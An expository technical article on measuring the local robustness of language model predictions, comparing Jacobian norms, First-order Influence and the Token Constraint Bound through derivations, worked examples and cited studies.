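# Measuring the local robustness of large language models by Jacobian norms and the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction

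## How a model chooses its next token, and what local robustness means

The local robustness of a language model's prediction is how much disturbance the prediction can take at a particular input before it changes. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Two prompts can have the same highest-scoring token, yet a slight disturbance may change it for only one of them. Researchers measure this difference with two kinds of number. The norm of the Jacobian measures how fast the model's output changes as one of its internal vectors changes. Epsilon-to-flip is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the highest-scoring token.

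### From a prompt to a top prediction

When the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, receives the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each integer, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through its layers. This model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, vectors with 4,096 entries, and 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

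Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" carries information about "Australia", and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The vector for a position after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer, and much of the literature calls it the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that at the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the next-token prediction can be read directly from it.

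What happens in between is less settled. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, decoded the hidden states of intermediate layers as if each were the last. They saw very little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the network. The "robustness" in their title is to changes in the model itself. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy when they deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Local robustness concerns how an intact model responds when only a vector changes.

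To predict the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position and rescales it, a step called the final normalisation. It then multiplies the resulting vector $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token and about 524 million entries in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The product $z = Wh$ contains a raw score, called a logit, for each token. A token gets a high logit when its row of $W$ is long and points in much the same direction as $h$.

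The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens have appreciable scores: "Canberra" with a logit of 4, "Sydney" with 3 and "Melbourne" with 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit, called the top prediction, is also the most probable. Some systems always output the top prediction. Others draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so a small shift in the probabilities can change the text even if the top prediction stays the same.

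The margin is the top token's logit minus a rival's, by default the runner-up's. Here it is 1, so the top token is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the runner-up. This ratio depends only on the margin, and adding the same amount to every logit changes neither. The top prediction flips when the margin over any rival falls to zero.

### Gradients, Jacobians and their norms

A margin of 1 is harder to overturn when the logits respond weakly to changes in the hidden state. Measuring that response requires derivatives and a way to measure the size of a change. The usual choice is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5.

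The gradient of a function with a single output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. It points in the direction where the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The Jacobian of a function with several outputs is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those outputs.

**Example.** Imagine a model with a hidden state of two numbers, $(x, y)$, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with logits

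$$z_A = x^2 + y + 1, \qquad z_B = x + y^2.$$

At the point (1, 1) the logits are 3 and 2, so A is the top prediction with a margin of 1. The Jacobian at that point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2x & 1 \\ 1 & 2y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x$ rises by 0.1, the first column of $J$ gives increases of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. The true new values are 3.21 and 2.1, so the estimate for A is off by 0.01. The Jacobian also depends on the point where we compute it. At (3, 1), its top-left entry would be 6 instead of 2. Similarly, in a real network, the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one depends on the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

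A norm condenses the matrix into one number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This matrix stretches changes along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and changes along (1, −1) by a factor of 1, so its spectral norm is 3.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* why the Frobenius norm can be read as an average. If independent random noise with a small variance $\epsilon$ is added to each input, the expected squared change in the output is, to first order, $\epsilon$ times the squared Frobenius norm. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 in a random direction moves the logits by a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{10/2}$, about 2.24, compared with 3 in the worst direction. These values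 are close in two dimensions, but the average and the worst case can be far apart in 4,096 dimensions, because a random perturbation has almost no component along any given direction.

A large Jacobian norm means that the logits can change quickly, but this change need not shrink the margin. In the small matrix, for example, a change along (1, 1), the direction of greatest stretch, raises both logits equally and so, to first order, doesn't affect the margin. The gradient of the margin is the difference between the two rows, (1, −1), which is the direction the matrix stretches least.

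### Origins in image classification

Both measures grew out of work on image classifiers, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier attacks on spam filters and other older models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign a different label. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. Perturbations of around 0.06 built for a particular network reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, whereas random noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable but left about half correctly labeled. Szegedy and colleagues also computed each layer's spectral norm, but warned that a large value does not prove that a small harmful perturbation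 exists. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) then gave a fast way to estimate the smallest label-changing perturbation from margins and gradients. Researchers had meanwhile used the Jacobian norm as a penalty during training, and Novak and colleagues measured it in thousands of trained image networks, where smaller norms were associated with better performance on new images. Research on image classifiers continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

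Tokens are discrete, so a token such as "capital" cannot be changed by one per cent the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore add the small perturbation to an embedding or a hidden state, and the result need not correspond to any text a person could type. But an edit that looks small on the page, such as replacing a word with a synonym, may change the model's vectors a lot.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

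Local robustness is a property of one prediction at one input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier "at point x" and only afterwards average it over a dataset. The value of local robustness also depends on which vector one perturbs and how one measures length.

Accuracy is the share of a test set that a model gets right. Unlike local robustness, it requires an answer key to measure, and it can stay almost the same when sensitivity changes a lot. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained the same small network on handwritten digits with and without a penalty on the Jacobian. The penalty reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy changed only from 98.9% to 99.0%.

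Confidence here means the probability that the softmax gives to the top token. It describes the output at a single point, whereas local robustness describes how the output changes nearby. Suppose that two prompts both produce the probabilities of the Canberra example, with a margin of 1. If the margin's gradient with respect to the input embeddings has length 0.5 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, then by a linear estimate the runner-up catches up after a perturbation of length 2 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from this difference in *Beyond Confidence* and argue that a high probability does not guarantee a resilient hidden state. The two quantities are still related, because a wider margin raises confidence and, other things equal, increases the perturbation needed to flip the prediction. Since the margin takes only a subtraction to compute,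 a more expensive robustness measure should provide information that the margin doesn't.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of their day were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found newer families that were both accurate and well calibrated.

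A language model can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 62.8% to 69.1% once it was tuned and prompted in its chat format, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.07 to 0.17. All six models showed the same pattern.

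Calibration and local robustness are separate properties. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that Guo and colleagues recommend, divides every logit by the same constant. This makes the probabilities less extreme and can greatly improve calibration. But the margin and its gradient shrink by the same factor, so the same perturbations flip the prediction as before.

### Three outcomes the measures might predict

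A number computed from a model's derivatives is worth having if it predicts something that people care about. There are three candidates.

Numerical noise can flip a prediction. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together, so the same prompt may yield slightly different hidden states on two runs. When the margin is small enough, the top token changes. Replacing a word or changing the formatting can also flip the answer, even when the meaning stays the same. Liu and colleagues name input variations and computational noise as causes of the internal "wobble" that their measure should capture.

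The remaining candidate is the wrong answer, which a model can give without any perturbation. The hope is that a guess will be easier to change than a fact the model learned well. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, tested a version of this idea by pushing hidden states along selected directions until the answer changed. On average, wrong answers changed with a smaller push. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, however, both right and wrong answers tended to need a stronger push.

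Success with one of these outcomes does not imply success with the others. Rounding errors are tiny, so a derivative taken at the original point has a fair chance of describing their effect. They are also not chosen to change the prediction, so the average direction may matter more than the worst one. A rewording can move the hidden state far outside the region where that derivative is accurate, and in a direction that is not random. Correctness depends on the world outside the model, so the geometry around the hidden state cannot determine whether an answer is correct.

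Liu and colleagues report a case in which a model's wrong answer was more stable than its right one by their measure, the Token Constraint Bound. The bound estimates how far the final hidden state can move before the probabilities change by a set amount. On one arithmetic word problem, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer with a bound of 8.20. When they added the clarification "7 days" to the question, the model gave a wrong answer with a bound of 46.97. The margin also rose, from 3.25 to 5.23. One problem is not enough to tell how common such cases are, or, since the bound and the margin rose together, whether the bound adds any information beyond the margin.

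## The norm of the Jacobian from hidden state to logits

The logit Jacobian contains the partial derivatives of all the logits with respect to one vector inside the model. Its norm depends mainly on which vector is chosen. For the vector at the very end of the network, the norm is the same for every prompt. For the vector one step earlier, the norm varies only with two lengths. For vectors in earlier layers, it depends on what the model computes for the prompt.

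### After the final normalisation

At this point the logits are $z = Wh$, and the derivative of a linear function is its matrix of coefficients:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = W.$$

The logit Jacobian is the same for every prediction a model makes, whether the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" or a string of random characters. Its norm can differ only between models.

A toy example in Quigley and Maynard (2026), *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, shows the same thing. Their small network takes a command such as "red west" and computes a target position in a plane as a linear function of its hidden state. The worst perturbation of length 0.5 therefore moves the position by 0.840 at every hidden state. In a language model, robust and fragile predictions differ here in their margins and in which tokens compete, but they have the same logit Jacobian. The probability Jacobian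 does vary because it depends on the output probabilities as well as on $W$, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Before the final normalisation

Let $x$ be the hidden state that leaves the last layer, with $D$ entries. Llama models use RMS normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for an older method. It divides $x$ by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

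$$h = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt D}.$$

Now add a small perturbation $\delta$ to $x$. The numerator changes by $\delta$. The length $\lVert x\rVert$ changes by $x^\top\delta/\lVert x\rVert$, since only the part of $\delta$ that points along $x$ makes $x$ longer. The quotient rule combines the two effects:

$$\frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x+\delta\rVert} - \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} \approx \frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)\delta.$$

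Multiplying by $\sqrt D$, the gains and $W$ gives the logit Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \frac{\sqrt D}{\lVert x\rVert}\; W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive the same factor for a normalisation without gains. The bracket removes the component of a perturbation along $x$, and the fraction in front makes the rest smaller as the norm of the hidden state grows.

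For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and both gains equal 1, the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13). A perturbation of length 0.1 along (3, 4) turns $x$ into (3.06, 4.08), which normalises to the same vector. A perpendicular perturbation of the same length moves the normalised vector by 0.028. If $x$ were (6, 8), the normalised vector would be the same, but the perpendicular perturbation would move it by only 0.014.

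The Jacobian now varies with the prompt, though not in a very informative way. Its squared Frobenius norm works out to

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right\rVert_F^2 = \frac{D\,\lVert W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\rVert_F^2 - \lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

Only the lengths of the hidden state and the logit vector depend on the prompt here. If both lengths are the same for two prompts, so is the Jacobian norm, even if one prompt has a margin of 0.1 and the other a margin of 10.

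Whether a larger $\lVert x\rVert$ makes a prediction more robust depends on the perturbation. Zhang and Sennrich show that multiplying the input of the normalisation by a constant leaves its output unchanged, so doubling $x$ halves the Jacobian norm while every logit stays the same. If the perturbation has a fixed length, the prediction becomes more robust, because a flip now takes a perturbation twice as long. Robustness is unchanged if the perturbation grows in proportion to $x$, as floating-point rounding errors roughly do.

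### From earlier layers and from the input

Hidden states from earlier layers pass through attention and feed-forward blocks before reaching the logits. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what it adds. The chain rule multiplies these matrices together, then by the normalisation factor and $W$. The identity term carries a perturbation forward even when it doesn't change what the block adds.

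Jaca and colleagues wrote out the Jacobian of each kind of block. For the usual feed-forward block it is

$$J(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{diag}(s_x)\,W_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(d_x)\,W_{\text{gate}}\right].$$

The three weight matrices are fixed, but the vectors $s_x$ and $d_x$ contain activations that the block computes from its input. A different prompt switches different internal units on or off, which changes the Jacobian.

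Attention computes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions. A perturbation changes the information being averaged, which would be a linear effect if the weights stayed fixed. But it also changes the weights, by an amount that depends on the other hidden states in the sequence. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Jaca and colleagues measured, the weights never concentrated entirely on a single position, so this second effect was present throughout.

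They found that feed-forward and attention blocks both amplify perturbations. The spectral norm of the feed-forward Jacobian exceeded 1 in every layer. The norm of the attention Jacobian for the whole sequence also exceeded 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly with the square root of the sequence length. Normalisation works against this amplification by shrinking the next block's input.

Each token position has its own Jacobian, because a perturbation at an early position can affect the last one through attention. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses these Jacobians to find which input tokens influence a prediction. It takes the Jacobian $J_t$ from the embedding at position $t$ to the final normalised hidden state and computes $\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert$ for a chosen direction $v$. To first order, this norm is the furthest that a perturbation of length 1 can move the final state along $v$. If $v$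 is the difference between two rows of $W$, the norm is the length of the gradient of the margin between those two tokens.

A Jacobian from one prompt is a poor guide to the effect of a perturbation on another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 50 concepts, such as trust or a geographic location, they used the Jacobian to compute the hidden-state direction that best promotes words for that concept, and they repeated this in several contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. In later layers they were closer, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2, where 1 means identical directions.

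### The worst direction and the average one

The spectral norm gives the gain in the worst direction, and the Frobenius norm reflects an average. To make the average exact, let $u$ be a random direction of length 1 in $D$ dimensions. The average of $uu^\top$ is $I/D$, since no direction is special, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert J\rVert_F^2}{D}.$$

The Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt D$ is therefore the root-mean-square gain in a random direction. Jaca and colleagues report the square of this gain, which exceeded 1 for the feed-forward blocks in all but the first few layers. The undivided Frobenius norm is hard to compare between models of different widths because it grows with $D$ even when the typical gain stays the same.

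The worst-case gain is between 1 and $\sqrt D$ times the root-mean-square gain, so it can be up to 64 times as large in a model with 4,096 dimensions. In Quigley and Maynard's toy network, 256 random perturbations of length 0.5 moved the position by 0.095 on average, about a ninth of the worst case.

Shafran and Geva weighted the logit changes in real models by the output probabilities and calculated the effective number of directions to which the output is sensitive. The median ranged from 23 to 47, or 0.7 to 1.2% of the available dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 47.2 out of 4,096. Most of a random perturbation therefore lies in directions that hardly affect that model's output. By this weighted measure, a perturbation in the worst direction moves the output at least nine times as far as the root-mean-square change from random perturbations of the same size.

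There are other ways to condense the matrix. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) points out that a "large" Jacobian has no single definition, and it measures the Jacobian of the softmax inside attention by its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. But replacing the norm doesn't solve the problems below, which come from measuring how far the logits move rather than whether their order changes.

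### Where the norm misleads

**A shift common to all logits.** Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the prediction, but the logit Jacobian counts it in full. Centring removes it. One subtracts the average row of the Jacobian from every row, which leaves all differences between logits as they were. If $V$ is the number of tokens, $\bar{\jmath}$ the average row and $J_c$ the centred Jacobian, then

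$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 = \lVert J_c\rVert_F^2 + V\,\lVert \bar{\jmath}\,\rVert^2.$$

The two-token Jacobian from the previous section had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives the centred rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The squared Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 1, so nine tenths of it came from a shift common to both logits, which cannot affect the prediction. The spectral norm falls from 3 to 1. Centring takes little computation, so there is no good reason to leave it out. Shafran and Geva's measure has a similar effect because it uses the probability-weighted standard deviation of the logit changes, and a common shift adds nothing to the standard deviation.

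Doubling every entry of $W$ doubles both the margin and its gradient, so the same perturbations flip the prediction, just as with temperature scaling. But the Jacobian norm, centred or not, doubles too. The norm measures only how fast the logits change, and how much they can change before the prediction flips depends on the margin. Comparing norms between two models is especially risky, because one model may produce logits on a larger scale.

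The Frobenius norm gives each of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens the same weight. If all rows of the Jacobian had about the same length, the top token and the runner-up would together account for one part in 64,000 of the squared norm, and almost all of the rest would come from tokens with no realistic chance of being chosen. The spectral norm can also mostly reflect such tokens, if the hidden-state direction that changes the logits most does so by changing the logits of thousands of rare tokens together.

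Shafran and Geva found evidence that few tokens matter. They pushed hidden states along random and concept-related directions and recorded which tokens became more probable. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. That is about 3,200 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, still far more than the handful that can overtake the top token after a small perturbation.

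One of their examples shows that high overall sensitivity need not mean high sensitivity towards a particular rival answer. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the hidden state is perturbed along a direction associated with green. This perturbation moves the output more than three times as strongly at the last position as at earlier ones, but little of that movement favours the word "green". Applied at the earlier token "green", seven positions back, the same perturbation has a 3.2 times larger first-order effect on the probability of that answer than at the last position, so choosing a position by overall response alone would give the wrong one.

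A natural remedy is to weight each token by its probability, which differentiating the probabilities instead of the logits does. Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the norm of the probability Jacobian in their image networks, but they don't give the figures.

### The rescaling objection

A more fundamental objection is that the norm depends on the scale of the hidden state. Suppose we change one layer to multiply its output by 10 and the next layer to divide its input by 10. The model still gives the same logits for every prompt, but the Jacobian with respect to the vector between the two layers is ten times smaller.

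Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that invertible preprocessing of a network's inputs can change the gradient a great deal. For example, dividing a feature by its standard deviation multiplies the derivative with respect to that feature by the standard deviation. They conclude that the size of the gradient may be a problematic guide unless one first explains the choice of input space. jacob_drori raised a related objection in an online comment on the claim that training makes Jacobians sparser. Shrinking a block's output shrinks all its derivatives, and stretching the activations along one direction changes only some of them, but neither should count as a change in how the model computes its answer.

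The gains $g$ of a language model's final normalisation can be applied in the normalisation step or folded into the unembedding matrix $W$. The Jacobian of the logits with respect to the normalised state is $W$ in the first case and $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ in the second. Both versions produce identical text, but their Jacobian norms generally differ.

Rescaling all coordinates of the hidden state by the same factor preserves the ranking of prompts by Jacobian norm within one model, but rescaling them by different factors can reverse it. Suppose a logit has gradient (3, 0) at one prompt and (0, 2) at another, so the first prompt looks more sensitive. If the model stored the first coordinate at twice the scale and compensated in later computation, the gradients would be (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), and the second prompt would look more sensitive. Epsilon-to-flip has the same weakness because it also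 measures the length of a perturbation.

How serious this is depends on where the perturbation comes from. Rounding acts on the numbers the computer stores, so those coordinates are the right ones for rounding errors. When someone claims that one prediction is more robust than another without specifying a source of perturbation, there is no comparable reason to choose particular coordinates.

### First-order Influence

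One response is to measure the perturbation by its effect on the output distribution instead of by its length. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, developed such a measure for image classifiers. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, applied it to language models under the name First-order Influence (FI). They usually restrict the output to a few options, such as the answers A to D of a multiple-choice question.

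Let $\omega$ be a perturbation of some part of the input or of the model's weights, and let $f = -\log p_{\text{top}}$, where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the probability of the predicted answer. The Fisher information matrix is

$$G = \sum_y p_y\, (\nabla \log p_y)(\nabla \log p_y)^\top,$$

with all gradients taken with respect to $\omega$. Under this metric, a small perturbation $\delta$ has the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, which is large when the output distribution changes a lot. FI is the largest squared change in $f$ per unit of squared length:

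$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_\delta \frac{(\nabla f^\top \delta)^2}{\delta^\top G\,\delta} = \nabla f^\top G^{-1}\, \nabla f.$$

When $G$ has no inverse, FI uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions that leave the output unchanged. Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For example, if the coordinates grow by a factor of $k$, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $k$ and $G$ by $k^2$, and these factors cancel in FI.

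Dai and colleagues tested whether FI can be used to identify the parts of an input that are most vulnerable to perturbation. They selected the 0.1% of embedding dimensions that a measure rated as most sensitive, perturbed them in the direction that lowers the predicted answer's probability, and recorded accuracy on four MMLU subjects. Lower accuracy indicated that the measure was better at identifying vulnerable dimensions.

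| Dimensions selected by | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 29.0% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Random choice | 28.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| SNIP | 26.2% | 66.9% | 74.6% |
| Jacobian norm | 24.5% | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| FI | 24.0% | 60.8% | 73.7% |

Choosing dimensions by any of the gradient-based measures damaged the two Qwen models far more than choosing at random. Pythia's accuracy started barely above the 25% expected from guessing. FI beat the Jacobian norm by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, but the table gives no error bars. The "Jacobian norm" in this comparison is the length of the gradient of $f$ alone, not the norm of the full logit Jacobian. On images, FI's advantage was sometimes much larger. When Dai and colleagues masked the ten pixels that each measure rated highest, Qwen-VL's accuracy at recognising actions fell from 81% to 32% with FI and to 67% with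 the Jacobian norm. With two newer models, though, FI led by only about 1 to 3 points.

Invariance probably doesn't explain these gains. SNIP multiplies each number by its own gradient, so rescaling individual coordinates doesn't change it either, yet it did no better than the Jacobian norm in any of the three language models. Shu and Zhu also compared FI with the Jacobian norm on handwritten digits, with mixed results. They added images of two overlapping digits to the training set and tried to detect these outliers. The two measures had almost the same ROC curves, which plot detections against false alarms, but FI was clearly more precise when outliers were rare.

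Invariance also has a price. Consider just two possible answers, where the top one has probability $p$, and a perturbation that changes $p$ at the rate $p'$. The gradient of $f$ is $-p'/p$, and the Fisher information is $p'^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Dividing the squared gradient by the Fisher information gives

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{p'^2}{p^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{p'^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The rate $p'$ cancels, so two predictions with the same confidence have the same FI, even if one barely responds to the perturbation and the other responds strongly.

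With more than two answers, FI is at most $(1-p)/p$. It reaches this limit whenever some perturbation can lower the top probability while keeping the other answers' probabilities in fixed proportion. With four answers, a hidden state with thousands of coordinates almost always allows such a perturbation. FI can fall below the limit for a single pixel or parameter, but even then it reflects how the output change divides among the answers, not how fast the output changes.

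Some published values exceed this limit. In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues (2025) map the FI of each pixel for a question on which the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.72. At that probability the limit is 0.39, but the map reaches 4.9. The plotted values must use some other scaling or come from an inaccurate matrix inverse.

Shu and Zhu's results for whole images fit the formula better. For one network, the 98th percentile of FI over the test images was 0.999, which corresponds to a top probability of 0.50, and the maximum was 3.579, which corresponds to 0.22. When the perturbation can change the entire hidden state and there are only a few possible answers, FI ranks predictions in the same order as their confidence.

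## The Jacobian of the probabilities and the Token Constraint Bound

The Token Constraint Bound is a tolerance divided by the norm of the probability Jacobian at the final hidden state $h$. In *How Stable is the Next Token?*, the ICLR 2026 version of *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues present it as the largest perturbation a model can withstand before its top prediction changes significantly. However, the bound limits the change in the whole set of probabilities, and the top token can change even when those probabilities change very little.

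### From logits to probabilities

Raising one logit raises that token's probability and lowers all the others, because they share a total of 1. The derivatives of the softmax are

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i\,p_j \quad (j \neq i),$$

or, as a matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. In the Canberra example, with probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, a small rise $t$ in the logit of "Canberra" raises its probability by $0.208t$ and lowers that of "Sydney" by $0.183t$.

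The chain rule then gives the probability Jacobian with respect to $h$:

$$J_p = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W.$$

Let $w_i$ be the row of $W$ for token $i$, and let $\mu = \sum_j p_j w_j$ be the average row, weighted by probability. Row $i$ of the product is

$$p_i w_i - p_i \sum_j p_j w_j = p_i\,(w_i - \mu).$$

A token therefore gains probability when $h$ moves in a direction that suits its row better than the average row. Adding up the squared lengths of these rows gives the closed form that Liu and colleagues derive:

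$$\lVert J_p\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2.$$

This norm avoids two faults of the logit Jacobian. It doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount, because adding the same vector to every row of $W$ also adds it to $\mu$. It also gives rare tokens very little weight, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand gets a weight of one in a million.

### What the Token Constraint Bound limits

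For a small perturbation $\delta$ of the hidden state, the change in the probability vector has a length of at most $\lVert J_p\rVert_F\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, to first order. If we are willing to tolerate a change of length $\epsilon$, the perturbation can be as long as

$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert J_p\rVert_F}.$$

This radius is the Token Constraint Bound. It is conservative under the linear estimate because its denominator is the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Dividing by the spectral norm instead would give the largest radius that the linear estimate allows.

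For example, if the rows of $W$ for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the hidden state $h = (4, 3, 1)$ produces the logits 4, 3 and 1. The closed form gives a norm of 0.387, so a tolerance of 1 gives a bound of 2.58. Moving $h$ by exactly that distance, away from Canberra's row and towards Sydney's, changes it to about (2.17, 4.83, 1), where "Sydney" has a probability of 92% and "Canberra" 6%. The probability vector has moved by 0.92, which is within the tolerance, but the top prediction has flipped.

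Liu and colleagues use a tolerance of 1 in all their experiments. They argue that the choice matters little because they compare bounds with each other. This argument fails because the same tolerance is safer for some predictions than for others.

### The condition for ruling out a flip

Let $g$ be the gap between the top two probabilities, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the probability vector. For a rival $j$ to catch up with the top token, its probability must gain at least $g$ relative to the top token's:

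$$\Delta_j - \Delta_{\text{top}} \geq g.$$

The left-hand side is the product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product is at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. A flip therefore requires

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \geq \frac{g}{\sqrt2},$$

and a tolerance below $g/\sqrt2$ rules it out. No weaker condition would do, because taking $g/2$ from the top token and giving it to the runner-up produces a tie with a change of exactly this length. In the Canberra example the gap is 0.446 and the tolerance must stay below 0.315. Since no gap can exceed 1, the tolerance can never exceed 0.707, and a tolerance of 1 doesn't rule out a flip for any prediction whatsoever.

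A smaller constant tolerance, such as the 0.01 that Liu and colleagues mention in an appendix, would satisfy the condition whenever the gap exceeds 0.014. It would also divide all the published bounds by 100, which would leave their order unchanged. Comparing predictions by their resistance to flips would require setting each prediction's tolerance according to its gap, which can change the order.

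Even with the right tolerance, the bound doesn't guarantee that smaller perturbations leave the prediction unchanged, because it uses the derivative at a single point. In the Canberra example, a tolerance of 0.315 gives a bound of 0.81, but moving $h$ to (3.5, 3.5, 1), a distance of only 0.71, already produces a tie. The softmax responds weakly when one token dominates and more strongly as the top two probabilities get closer, so the derivative at the starting point underestimates how much the probabilities change before a flip.

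The error grows quickly with confidence. Take two tokens whose rows are a distance $D$ apart, with a margin $m$. The hidden state has to move by $m/D$ to produce a tie. The bound with the largest safe tolerance works out to

$$\frac{g/\sqrt2}{\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\,D} = \frac{\sinh m}{D},$$

where $\sinh m = (e^m - e^{-m})/2$. At a margin of 1 this is 18% too large. At a margin of 5 it is about 15 times too large.

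A guarantee for perturbations of any size requires a bound on the derivative at every point, called a Lipschitz constant. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the change in the softmax probabilities is at most half as long as the change in the logits. Many earlier papers had assumed a factor of 1. The factor approaches one half when two tokens share almost all the probability equally. Together with the $\sqrt2$ condition, this result implies that no perturbation of $h$ shorter than $\sqrt2\,g/\lVert W\rVert$ can flip the prediction, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the spectral norm of $W$.

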